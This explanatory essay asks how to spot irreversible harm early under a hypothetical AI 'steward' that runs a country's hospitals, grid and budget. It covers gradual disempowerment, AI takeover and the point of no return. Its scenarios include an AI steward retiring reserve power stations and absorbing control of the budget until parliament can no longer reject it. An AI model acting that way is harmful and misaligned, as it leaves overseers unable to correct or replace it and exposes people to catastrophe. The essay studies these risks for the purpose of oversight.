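# Early warning of irreversible harm under an AI steward: why outcome data arrive too late and what to measure instead

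## What a good record under an AI steward leaves out

An AI steward is a hypothetical AI system that people entrust with running much of a society's economy, services or government. Outcome data, such as death rates and incomes, measure how people are faring now. If people under a steward lived longer and earned more every year, that would be good evidence that they were better off, but much weaker evidence on whether the society could still change course in twenty years, whether anyone could take over if the system failed, and whether a disaster was becoming more likely.

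Governments have begun to hand parts of this work to AI, and the United Arab Emirates has a particularly ambitious plan. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, an official statement of April 2026, the government aims to move half of its sectors and services within two years to agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little human supervision. The stated purpose is "autonomous execution and decision-making", and the government will assess its ministers partly on the speed of adoption. In late November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform. Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* lists four targets: train 80,000 federal employees in AI, cut the time government operations take by at least half, improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent, and keep at least 90 per cent of the systems on secure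 government infrastructure. A ministry could meet all four without knowing whether its staff could still do the work with the agents switched off.

Other countries are moving the same way, more cautiously. Nearly all members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, already use AI in government. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that act. The working group's members also think the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for governing it. Still, a system that issues permits under a minister's supervision is a long way from a steward that runs a country.

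### The case for judging by results

The natural way to judge a steward is by what happens to people under it, and the case for doing so is strong. People care about length of life and income for their own sake, or nearly so, and both are hard to dispute whatever one's politics. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure*, defends death rates as a test of economic performance because the causes of early death are often economic. He adds that differences in mortality between groups can expose gender bias and racial disparities. If a steward raised the average while neglecting a minority, counting that minority's deaths separately would probably reveal the neglect.

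Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* discusses a philosophical version of the argument. It imagines an "algocrat", an AI system that governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. Many philosophers are instrumentalists about democracy, meaning they think it is justified because it tends to produce more peace, prosperity, respect for rights and other good results than the alternatives. Lechterman points out that if an algocrat produced even better results, and was reliable and hard to manipulate, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing over power as a moral obligation. He also cites a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons.

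A defender of outcome data can add that the alternatives are imprecise. There is no agreed unit for measuring a society's control over its own future. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but they warn that the scale has no calibration and no threshold. A critic using such measures could claim to find hidden decline under any government, however good.

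Lechterman sets out replies in defense of democracy. Some philosophers value it as part of a society of equals. Others think people would feel alienated from a world they had not made, even if it served their interests. To accept these replies, an instrumentalist would have to care about something besides results, and plenty of people won't. But even someone who cares only about results faces a difficulty, because they should care about results over the coming decades, and outcome data cover only what has already happened.

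### Measures that move too late

A lagging indicator is a measure that changes only after a harm has occurred. A leading indicator changes before the harm, early enough that people could in principle prevent it. The same measure can be either, depending on the harm. A rise in deaths among people waiting for ambulances is a lagging indicator of slow ambulances, but it may be a leading indicator of the collapse of the whole emergency service.

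Lagging indicators are adequate for most of what governments do. If a new hospital rota kills patients, the death rate rises, somebody notices, and the hospital prevents further deaths by going back to the old rota. But lagging indicators are inadequate for harms that have a point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent or undo the harm by any means they could bear.

The point of no return can come well before anything visibly goes wrong. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people who plan around AI risk should care about the day they lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which might come years before any AI system holds political power. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition to slowing down has become too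 strong to overcome. It is already too late, even though no AI system has taken power through a war or an election. Kokotajlo concedes that influence might decline gradually over several years, so that any single date would be approximate. That would make the point of no return harder to locate, but a late measurement would be no more useful.

### Three harms that a rising standard of living can accompany

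Suppose that one AI system runs the hospitals, power grid and public budget of a country of ten million people. Life expectancy and real incomes have risen every year since the handover, but three things could still be going wrong.

The first is lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain possible for a society. In the example country, the system that runs the budget gradually shifts the state's revenue from taxes on wages to the profits of automated firms. Taxes fall and services improve. Parliament still votes on the budget every year, but no member has understood it for some time. Because rejecting the budget would only interrupt payments, the members one year give up their power to do so, and everyone is richer the next day.

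*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a state of this kind. With AI in its administration, police and courts, it might look "highly efficient and even benevolent", with less crime, less petty corruption, more revenue and better public services, while its citizens might become less and less able to influence how it governs them. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them what to enact, how to draft it and even what the law is. The gains and the loss have the same causes. A security service that can predict crime can also predict protest, and can stop both. A state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes can cut them, but it also has less reason to listen to its citizens. The closest thing to evidence for that last step comes from states that live on oil revenue, which the paper cites as already more independent of their citizens than states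 that must tax them.

This argument is about what might happen, and nobody has observed the full process. One objection is that earlier waves of automation made people richer without taking away their power. Kulveit and colleagues answer that governments and firms still needed human labour throughout, and that this need was a large part of why they stayed responsive to people. The disagreement is therefore about whether votes and laws would be enough without that need. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly insist that delegation alone doesn't show that people have lost power, because they may still be able to revise the arrangement or replace the system. But they also point out that a large and healthy population can be permanently without influence, so if the loss did occur, outcome data such as death rates might never show it.

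Lock-in also doesn't require an obvious mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control at the scale of humanity as a gradual accumulation of local delegations, many of them individually rational. In such a process, lock-in happens when people remove the last practical way to reverse course, and they may regard that step as routine.

Competence erosion is the loss, through disuse or lack of training, of people's ability to do a task without AI. In the example country's hospitals, the system reads every scan and sets every dose. The doctors who used to do this have retired, and their successors have never done it unaided. The system makes fewer errors than the doctors did, so patients are better off, but every hour that a trainee practises alone slightly harms somebody's health. An administrator who looked only at outcome data would stop trainees from practising alone.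 Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in abilities that they think AI will soon replace, so skills may start to decline even before AI is introduced.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this mathematically. In the model, people are most vulnerable in the long run when AI is perfectly reliable, because they never have occasion to practise. The model also has a critical level of AI capability beyond which a small further improvement can trigger a sudden loss of human skill. This threshold follows from the form of the equations, and no one has measured it.

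Competence erosion often leads to dependence, a state in which withdrawing an AI system would cause serious harm, whether or not the system behaves well. Dependence can also occur without competence erosion. A country might have thousands of capable doctors and still depend on the system because only the system holds the patient records.

The remaining harm is a rising chance of catastrophe. The system that runs the grid retires some of the reserve power stations and spare transformers that the country pays for every year but almost never uses. It also runs the lines closer to their limits, and electricity gets cheaper. Suppose these changes raise the yearly chance of a blackout lasting weeks from one in a thousand to one in fifty. Even then, most decades would pass without such a blackout, and in each year without one, people would be better off than before because their electricity would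 be cheaper.

Running everything through one system makes this worse. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, humanity has been resilient because its many parts have tended to fail for different reasons. In the example country, a single software fault could stop the grid and the hospitals on the same night. Precursors, which are minor failures or near misses that share causes with a catastrophe, may occur beforehand. An overload that the system clears with seconds to spare is a precursor, but it does not affect the death rate because it kills nobody.

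### Irreversible, or only slow and costly to undo

People often call a harm irreversible when they mean that undoing it would take a long time or a lot of money. By that standard, almost any useful delegation would appear to risk irreversible harm, and a warning system would sound constantly.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a civilizational collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable. Failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that a collapse is permanent; that takes evidence about why restoration would remain out of reach. By that test, the "irreversible" loss of skill in *The enrichment paradox* looks reversible, though very slowly. In the model, people learn in proportion to the skill that is still around to learn from. If the learning rate is α and a small remnant ε of the old skill survives or comes back from outside, recovery starts at the rate α × ε. With illustrative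 values of 0.5 a year for α and 1 per cent for ε, the society at first regains only half a percentage point of its former skill per year.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a looser standard. Its "reversibility threshold" is the point beyond which normal institutional processes can no longer rebuild human capacity, because no institution could justify the expense when AI systems do the job better. A determined public might still choose to pay. The point of no return lies between this threshold and strict impossibility, because it depends on what people could bear if they had to, and they could bear more than institutions would normally fund.

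In the hospital example, training a new generation of doctors to work unaided might take ten years and require teachers from abroad. The AI system can keep treating patients in the meantime, so the loss of skill is reversible, though reversing it is slow and expensive. It stops being reversible if no country has teachers left to send, or if the people who want the programme cannot get it into a budget they no longer control. In the second case, an ordinary loss of skill becomes permanent because control of the budget is locked in.

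### What to measure earlier

If outcome data can stay good while all this goes on, the warning has to come from other measurements. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats welfare, distribution and dependency, resilience, and legitimacy as separate results of adopting AI, on the grounds that economic gains do not determine the rest. That is a good reason to measure them separately too, since in a single averaged score a large enough rise in income would cancel out any loss of resilience.

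The candidate indicators fall into three groups. Trajectory indicators measure where a society is heading, such as the range of options still open to it. In the example country, one could measure how much of next decade's spending a newly elected parliament would be free to change. Kulveit and colleagues propose several others, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Fragility indicators measure how badly a system would fail under a shock it has not yet experienced. One example is the number of hospitals that can keep treating patients during a planned shutdown of the AI system. Reversibility indicators measure the time, money and authority needed to undo a delegation to AI. For the budget, that means how many months and how much money it would take to put human officials back in charge, and whose consent it would require.

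These families of measures do not match the three harms one to one. Competence erosion among doctors would show up in both the shutdown drill and the time needed to take back the hospitals. None of the measures is as plain as a death count, and some would be easy to satisfy on paper. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns that formal channels for contesting AI decisions can give an institution the legitimacy to delegate even more. A count of appeals offices would then improve as control declined. It would be better to track how many decisions are overturned on appeal, though even that number could be low because the decisions were good.

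Any measure must give enough warning to correct the problem. The response time is the interval between a confirmed warning and a completed correction. If the example country needs six years to train crews who can run the grid by hand, a measure that changes four years before the point of no return comes too late to be a leading indicator of that harm, even though it changes before anyone has been hurt.

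## Working out whether outcome data can arrive in time

The grid crews who need six years of training when only four remain are one case of a general test. Counting all dates in years from the handover to the AI steward, outcome data can protect people from a harm only if:

> date the harm first shows + years needed to tell it from noise + response time < point of no return

Suppose that poor maintenance of the example country's grid starts to lengthen blackouts in year 3, engineers need four years of figures to be sure of it, and repairs take six years. The repairs are then finished in year 13. If the point of no return is year 15, the blackout figures arrive in time. If the point of no return is year 12, they arrive a year too late, though better statistics might let engineers detect the trend a year sooner. If it is year 8, better statistics can't help, because even repairs started in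 year 3 would not be finished until year 9.

When a harm first shows depends on how it comes about. Doctors can often estimate how long a disease takes to appear from similar diseases. The loss of a backup shows only when the backup is needed, and nobody knows when that will be, so a planner should assume that it will be too late. The years needed to tell a harm from noise depend on how fast it grows compared with how much the figures normally vary. A statistician can estimate that normal variation from past records. Any delay in publishing the figures adds to the wait. Response time includes deciding, finding the money, and then training or building, and a drill gives a better estimate than a guess.

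The point of no return is the hardest of the four terms to estimate. One approach is to list what the correction would need, such as teachers, spare transformers or a majority in parliament, and estimate when the scarcest item will run out. The estimate will be a range, such as year 8 to year 15. Because being late is much worse than being early, it makes sense to compare the early end of the range with a pessimistic total for the other three terms.

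### Lost skill under a flat death rate

In the example country's hospitals, suppose that clinical skill halves for every five years without practice. The share left after t years is

> S(t) = (1/2)^(t/5)

Suppose also that once S(t) falls below 40 per cent of its starting level, there are too few competent doctors to train the others, and that no other country can send teachers. S(t) reaches 0.4 at t = 5 × log₂(1/0.4) = 5 × 1.32, or about 6.6 years.

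The death rate stays flat all that time. It is an average of the death rate when the AI works and the death rate when doctors work alone, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Lost skill causes more deaths only when doctors work alone, which never happens if the AI never fails. Real systems do fail, but if the AI is down for one day a year and hospital deaths double that day, the annual total rises by 1/365, or 0.27 per cent, which nobody would notice. Anyone who looked at that day on its own would see the problem immediately, so an outage is in effect an unplanned test. A hospital could learn the same thing more safely from a planned one.

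The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured for a whole profession. Skill falls to the 40 per cent level in 4.0 years if its half-life is three years, and in 13.2 years if its half-life is ten. If the country could recover from as little as 20 per cent, it would have 11.6 years with the five-year half-life. Suppose instead that practising doctors kept their skill for life and only new recruits lacked it. With 35-year careers and an even spread of ages, 1/35 of the original doctors would retire each year, and the country would reach 40 per cent after 21 years. With both retirement and the five-year half-life, it would take 5.4 years.

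A warning also has to come before the threshold by at least the time it takes to respond. If hospitals need two years to bring back regular unaided practice, and skill keeps falling until they do, someone has to confirm the loss by year 4.6, when doctors still have 53 per cent of their skill. An alarm set at the 40 per cent threshold would come two years too late.

### Confirming a slow drift

Some harms do show up in the death rate, but slowly. Suppose mortality in the example country rises by 0.5 per cent a year, while influenza, heatwaves and chance make each year's figure vary with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. After one year, the rise is a quarter of that standard deviation.

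The usual method is to fit a straight line through the annual figures and ask whether its slope is at least two standard errors above zero. The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in the estimated slope. For n figures in consecutive years, with independent noise of standard deviation σ, it is

> SE = σ / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

The quantity under the root is the sum of the squared distances of the years from the middle year. It grows roughly with the cube of n, because each extra year adds a data point and also lengthens the period the data cover. With a slope of 0.5 and σ of 2, the slope reaches two standard errors when n(n² − 1) is at least 12 × (2 × 2/0.5)², which is 768. The value of n(n² − 1) is 720 for nine yearly figures and 990 for ten, so ten are needed.

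Ten is optimistic, because when the true slope is exactly at the threshold, the estimated slope is as likely to fall below it as above it. The table gives the number of figures needed for that roughly even chance of exceeding the threshold and for an 80 per cent chance, assuming the size of the noise is already known from past records.

| Upward drift per year (noise 2%) | Annual figures for about an even chance of detection | Annual figures for an 80% chance |
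|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 8 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 12 |
| 0.25% | 15 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 27 | 34 |

Halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the drift. Counting deaths every month instead of every year barely helps, because monthly figures are proportionally noisier. Detection takes longer than the table shows if bad years tend to follow bad years, or if mortality was already falling and the harm only slows the improvement. A statistician who fits one line to the years before the handover and another to the same number of years after it needs twelve annual figures for each line to detect a change of 0.5 per cent a year.

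Drift is easier to detect in the figures for the cause of death behind it. Suppose the whole drift comes from one cause that accounts for a twentieth of all deaths. Deaths from that cause are then rising by 10 per cent of their starting level each year, and three annual figures are enough to detect the rise even if their noise is 4 per cent. But somebody has to know which cause to look at, because anyone who checks hundreds of causes will find some that rise by chance.

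If the example country has 90,000 deaths a year, the drift will have killed about 20,000 people by the time all ten figures are in. With a six-year response time, the correction is complete in about year 16, even if the drift began at the handover. Despite the delay and the deaths, that is soon enough for a harm that people can still reverse in year 20.

### Steady pay while work changes

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish study of AI chatbots, shows how much can change at work while standard economic outcomes stay the same. The researchers surveyed workers in eleven occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the late-2024 survey. The researchers matched the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation, and compared chatbot users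 with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Work had changed considerably. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied chatbots and trained people to use them, 93 per cent of workers had tried one and 28 per cent used one daily. About 17 per cent of users in workplaces with employer initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with 8 per cent of users elsewhere. About a third of the new AI-related tasks were checking AI output or handling ethics and compliance. But pay and recorded hours had not measurably changed. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent, and they found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

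The simplest explanation is that chatbots don't affect pay or hours much, and that no harm is coming. People have rearranged their work around new software many times without becoming poorer. Humlum and Vestergaard favour the explanation that employers are absorbing the change by reorganising tasks, as they did when computers were first spreading and firms spent years on training and integration before the results appeared in economic statistics. Workers may also overestimate how much time they save, or accept easier work instead of higher pay. All of these explanations fit a flat line up to the end of 2024, and only data from later years can distinguish between them.

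Chatbots may have affected users and non-users equally, in which case comparing the two groups would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this in several ways. The eleven occupations kept a stable share of about 20 per cent of all Danish hours and earnings, and 99.5 per cent of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. A large hidden effect therefore looks unlikely. Jobs for people early in their careers did decline in several of the occupations. Those workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of that fall. Some employers may have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI they had not yet adopted, and this comparison between workplaces would miss that effect.

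The study suggests that two years of steady pay and hours would give somebody judging a steward only weak evidence about whether the organisation of work is changing. It does not show that the change is harmful. Official records of occupation did show an early change that pay records did not. By December 2024, chatbot users had increased their hours in their most recent occupation by about 4 per cent of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more of them had switched occupations.

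The study's records end in December 2024 and the paper came out in March 2026, so even its newest data were fifteen months old by then. The records also describe chatbots rather than the agents that governments are now deploying.

### Catch rates and the northern cod

An outcome can also stay good because people get better at using up what is left. Commercial catch rates off Newfoundland and Labrador held up while the northern cod stock fell, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992. A catch rate is the weight of fish a boat brings in for a given amount of fishing. It equals the size of the stock multiplied by its catchability, the fraction of the stock that this amount of fishing removes. If the stock halves and catchability doubles, the catch rate stays the same.

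Research vessels sample poor fishing grounds as well as good ones. According to *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, the share of research tows that brought up less than 100 kilograms rose from 76 per cent in 1981 to 97 per cent in 1992, while the share that brought up between 100 and 500 kilograms fell from 22 per cent to 2 per cent. But the share above 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 per cent until 1992, when it dropped to zero. A trawler crew that knew how to find the dense patches could therefore have kept filling its nets almost until 1992, even as cod became scarcer elsewhere.

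*Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* found that catch rates did fall for fixed gear, meaning nets and traps that stay in one place and cannot follow the fish. Inshore fishermen left their nets out for longer and caught smaller fish, and their unreported catches may have tripled by the late 1980s and early 1990s. So some commercial data did contain a warning, even while official catch figures were becoming less reliable.

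How early the warning came depends on what happened to the fish, which is disputed. Both of those studies describe a gradual decline, which would mean that the research tows contained usable evidence for most of a decade. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, argue that large numbers of cod also moved south in the early 1990s. About 450,000 tonnes gathered there at four times the density of the 1980s, and every measure in the south rose, including the research surveys, while the stock as a whole declined. If they are right, even a good survey could mislead anyone who looked at only part of the sea. Researchers on both sides identified these patterns after the collapse, when they were much easier to recognise.

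The parallel is close when a steward manages a reserve. Suppose the example country's grid has fewer spare transformers every year, but the AI system gets better at moving them to wherever a transformer is about to fail. Blackouts stay rare until there are too few spares to move. The blackout rate corresponds to the catch rate, and a count of the spares corresponds to the research survey.

### Asbestos and the decades before disease

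Data on deaths from asbestos arrive late because the diseases it causes take decades to develop. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes and that usually kills within a year of the first symptoms, appears on average about 40 years after a person first breathes in the dust. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, give 20 to 25 years for lung cancer, and put the peak of British mesothelioma deaths some 50 to 60 years after the peak of asbestos imports. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) reports 2,146 deaths from the disease in 2024, and attributes most present-day deaths to the heavy industrial use of asbestos between 1950 and 1980. Annual deaths were around 2,500 in the 2010s, about ten times as many as in the early 1970s.

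Someone who breathed in enough asbestos dust in 1955 passed the point of no return that year, but the harm first showed in about 1995. Better statistics could not have made that person's death a useful warning for them, though it could still have been one for workers who started later. Britain was slow to act on such warnings. The factory inspector Lucy Deane reported injuries from asbestos dust in 1898. In about 1899 a London doctor saw a patient of 33 who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked the claim. There was no proper health study until 1930, when government inspectors found lung scarring in 66 per cent of workers with at least 20 years in the industry and in none with less than four. Britain introduced dust regulations in 1931 and prosecuted two offenders in the following 37 years.

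The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* points out that Britain decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report. Outcome data existed for much of that century, so the larger problem was the government's slow response, which earlier measurement would not have fixed. In its case studies of other hazards, the agency found many examples of people ignoring both early warnings and what it calls "loud and late" ones.

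After 1931, factories gradually reduced dust, so whenever researchers confirmed a cancer risk, the industry could reply that the deaths came from old conditions. Nobody could know the risk under the new conditions, because too few people had worked in them for the 20 to 25 years that lung cancer takes to appear. By the time enough people had, conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna" and consider it a major reason why prevention often comes too late. The same problem applies directly to AI, because developers replace systems every few months. If a system does harm that takes even five years to show, its developer can truthfully say that nobody uses that version any more.

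### When an outcome does lead

Outcome data can still be useful as early warnings. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents a model of when countries fall into civil war or lose their democratic institutions. The researchers built it for the Political Instability Task Force, which the US Central Intelligence Agency funds. They matched each of 117 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003 with three stable countries from the same region and year, then looked for differences two years before the outbreak.

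The model needed only four variables: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Other variables being equal, a country at the 75th percentile of infant mortality had nearly seven times the odds of instability of a country at the 25th percentile, so infant mortality served as a leading indicator. The model correctly classified more than 80 per cent of both outbreaks and stable cases, and still about 75 per cent when it used data from four years beforehand.

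They also tested the model as a forecast, using only earlier data to estimate the risk for each year from 1995 to 2004. Of the 21 outbreaks in that decade, 18 occurred in countries the model had placed in the top fifth for risk. That top fifth also included 233 cases in which a country stayed stable that year, so about thirteen warnings were wrong for each one that was right.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the predictive power of Goldstone and colleagues' model varied over time. It was highest in exactly the years used for the original forecasting test and fairly poor afterwards. The uprisings in Arab countries, which broke out under autocracies, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

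Under an AI steward, infant mortality could stop predicting instability. It probably helped to forecast instability because governments that fail to prevent infant deaths tend to be weak or neglectful in other ways. A steward could bring infant mortality close to zero with excellent clinics while parliament lost control of the budget. Forecasts based on the old statistics would then show a lower risk of instability. Regime type was also a much stronger predictor. The odds of instability were more than 30 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly divided factions as in full autocracies. Goldstone and colleagues took this as a reason to study institutions before economic conditions, and it is also a reason to measure the institutions under a steward directly.

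### Tracing the causal path back from the harm

If the outcome data for a harm fail the timing test, the next step is to look for something that changes earlier on the way to it. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for finding such signs in AI progress, which it calls canaries after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Experts first list the milestones on the way to an event that would transform society. They then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B possible. Finally, they pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows and the bottlenecks that everything after them depends on.

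One of their examples is the use of AI to manipulate voters. They suggest first asking people who run online influence campaigns, because they know what currently limits them. Suppose these people say that targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Specialists in language technology and researchers who study how language develops in children and animals would then map the abilities a more convincing bot would need. If detecting a speaker's mood turned out to support many of the other abilities, regulators could watch research on mood detection and act before an election.

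Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that this work is preliminary. They also tried the method on AI that performs at the level of an average adult. They interviewed 25 experts but drew the graph themselves, although the method's value is supposed to come from experts arguing over the graph. The arrows have no timescales, so a canary might give ten years' notice or none. Someone also has to name the harm before the method can start. Cremer and Whittlestone think a wrong graph is still better than each expert's private hunch, which is plausible, but only a record of predictions could confirm it.

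The same procedure can trace a harm under a steward back to its causes. In the example country, patients die in a long outage because doctors can't treat them unaided. The doctors may have lost their skill, or only the AI system may be able to open the patient records. Doctors lose skill when they stop practising unaided, and they stop when the hospital's rota no longer leaves time for it. Access to records is a bottleneck, while hours of unaided practice have many outgoing arrows because they affect the skill of current doctors, the education of trainees and the supply of future teachers.

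Each candidate then has to pass the timing test, which adds the timescales missing from the graph. Suppose that examiners score doctors' unaided work once a year, with an error of five points on a scale that starts at 100. With a five-year half-life, the expected scores are 100 at the handover, 87 a year later and 76 a year after that. The slope is about 12 points a year, and its standard error with three scores is 5/√2, or about 3.5 points a year, so the decline is clear by year 2. The response takes two years, so the correction comes at year 4, well before the point of no return at year 6.6. The calculation requires a score from the time of the handover. Without one, the examiners would start a year or more late and would not know how much skill the doctors had already lost.

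The rota would give even earlier notice, since a manager can see within months that practice hours have gone. But the earlier a measure comes on the path to harm, the less reliably it predicts the harm. Doctors might keep their skill by practising in simulators, or lose it despite the hours because they practise only on easy cases. If there are three steps between a measure and the harm, and each follows from the one before with a probability of 80 per cent, the harm follows only about half the time. It makes sense to base expensive decisions on the measure closest to the harm that still passes the timing test, which here is the skill score. A fall in practice hours would then be a reason to test the doctors sooner.

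## What years without a catastrophe can prove

Clinical skill declines a little every year, so examiners can track it with annual scores, but a blackout that lasts for weeks produces no outcome data until it happens. After 20 years without one, the steward's supporters will cite its record as evidence that it is safe. We can calculate how strong that evidence is.

### The largest risk a quiet record allows

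Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, p, and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The probability of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The higher the risk, the luckier a country would have to be to get through 20 years unharmed, and statisticians usually stop believing in luck when its probability falls below 5 per cent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, work out the largest risk that passes this test:

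> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In an early drug trial, a handful of patients may all escape a side effect that is actually common, and a short run of years without a catastrophe can mislead in the same way. At 95 per cent confidence, 20 years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 14 per cent, or one catastrophe every seven years or so. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent takes 299 such years, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes nearly 3,000. A common shortcut for estimating the bound is to divide three by the number of cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this "rule of 3" as a regulatory requirement for side effects that nobody has yet seen in a trial.

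The bound does not mean there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk is above 14 per cent. An engineer who had good reason to think the risk tiny before the handover may still think so afterwards. But that reason has to come from the engineering, because 20 years without a catastrophe are too few to show that the risk is tiny.

Counting hospital-years instead of years gives more data only about failures that start in one hospital at a time, as fires do. If the example country has 200 hospitals, 20 years without a catastrophe make 4,000 hospital-years, and the bound for such failures falls below 0.1 per cent. For a software fault that would stop all 200 on the same night, the hospitals count as one system with 20 years of data.

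### Comparing a safer steward with a riskier one

Twenty years without a catastrophe does little to show whether a steward's yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The probability of such a record is 82 per cent (0.99^20) at the higher risk and 98 per cent (0.999^20) at the lower, so the record favours the lower risk by a factor of 98/82, or 1.2. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the steward is the safer kind at 55 per cent. The factor would reach 20 after about 330 years without a catastrophe.

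The record is stronger evidence against a very dangerous steward. With a yearly risk of 10 per cent, only 12 per cent of countries would get through 20 years without a catastrophe, so a record of 20 such years favours the 0.1 per cent hypothesis by a factor of eight.

NASA was in a similar position with the Space Shuttle. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of the 24 successes before it was 79 per cent if the engineers were right and nearly 100 per cent if the managers were right, so the successes supported the managers' estimate over the engineers' by a factor of less than 1.3.

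Both groups were probably too optimistic. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) cites a later reconstruction that put the risk of the early flights between 1 in 12 and 1 in 10. At those odds, a run of 24 successes has a probability of 8 to 12 per cent, so NASA had been lucky, but not extremely lucky. The zero-event bound for 24 flights is 11.7 per cent, so the flight record alone would not have ruled out the reconstructed risk. The reconstruction benefits from hindsight, because its model includes causes that engineers recognised only after losing two Shuttles. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed assessment just before the Challenger flight would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true value.

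### If the risk is rising

Both calculations assume the risk stays constant. If it varies, 20 quiet years still limit the average yearly risk to about 14 per cent, but they put no such limit on the risk next year. Suppose the yearly chance of a long blackout starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every three years as the AI system retires reserve power stations. The country still has a 67 per cent chance of 20 quiet years, and in the 21st year the risk is 10 per cent.

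Experience does not necessarily reduce risk. Hamlin (2011) reconstructed the space shuttle's risk for NASA in *Shuttle Risk Progression* and found that it barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell in steps after accidents had exposed those causes. It could also rise, for example when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance. According to Benjamin and colleagues, a change in how NASA applied insulating foam to the fuel tank unexpectedly raised the total risk by about 80 per cent. Shuttles kept landing safely until 2003, when foam damage destroyed Columbia.

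Risk is even less likely to stay constant under an AI steward, because developers keep replacing the system. If they released a new version every six months, at most the last six months of a 20-year record would come from the current version.

### When most of the loss comes from one year

Losses also differ in size, and a few enormous ones may account for most of the total. Suppose that blackouts in the example country kill 10 people in an ordinary year, and that once in 200 years a blackout kills 10,000 more. The expected yearly toll is 10 + 10,000/200, or 60. But there is a 90 per cent chance that any given 20 years will contain no such blackout, in which case the average yearly toll will be 10. Most governments that relied on 20 years of their own records would therefore underestimate the expected toll by a factor of six, while the few whose records included a large blackout would overestimate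 it by a factor of more than eight.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to have a large effect on the average. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with people's heights. If Americans had the same average height as now but a heavy-tailed distribution, 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them one by one would see a long run of tiny people, then a single person who changed the average sharply.

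Wars resemble this. Clauset found that the sizes of the larger wars between 1823 and 2003 fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x^(−α), with α about 1.5. When α is below 2, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average of past wars never converges, however long the record gets. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, point out that the real average must be finite, because no war can kill more people than are alive. They included that limit in their analysis of 565 conflicts over 2,000 years and found that the true average was at least 1.5 times the average in the data. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which includes a later version of the work, puts the factor at three or more. The gap between these two figures suggests how imprecise such corrections are.

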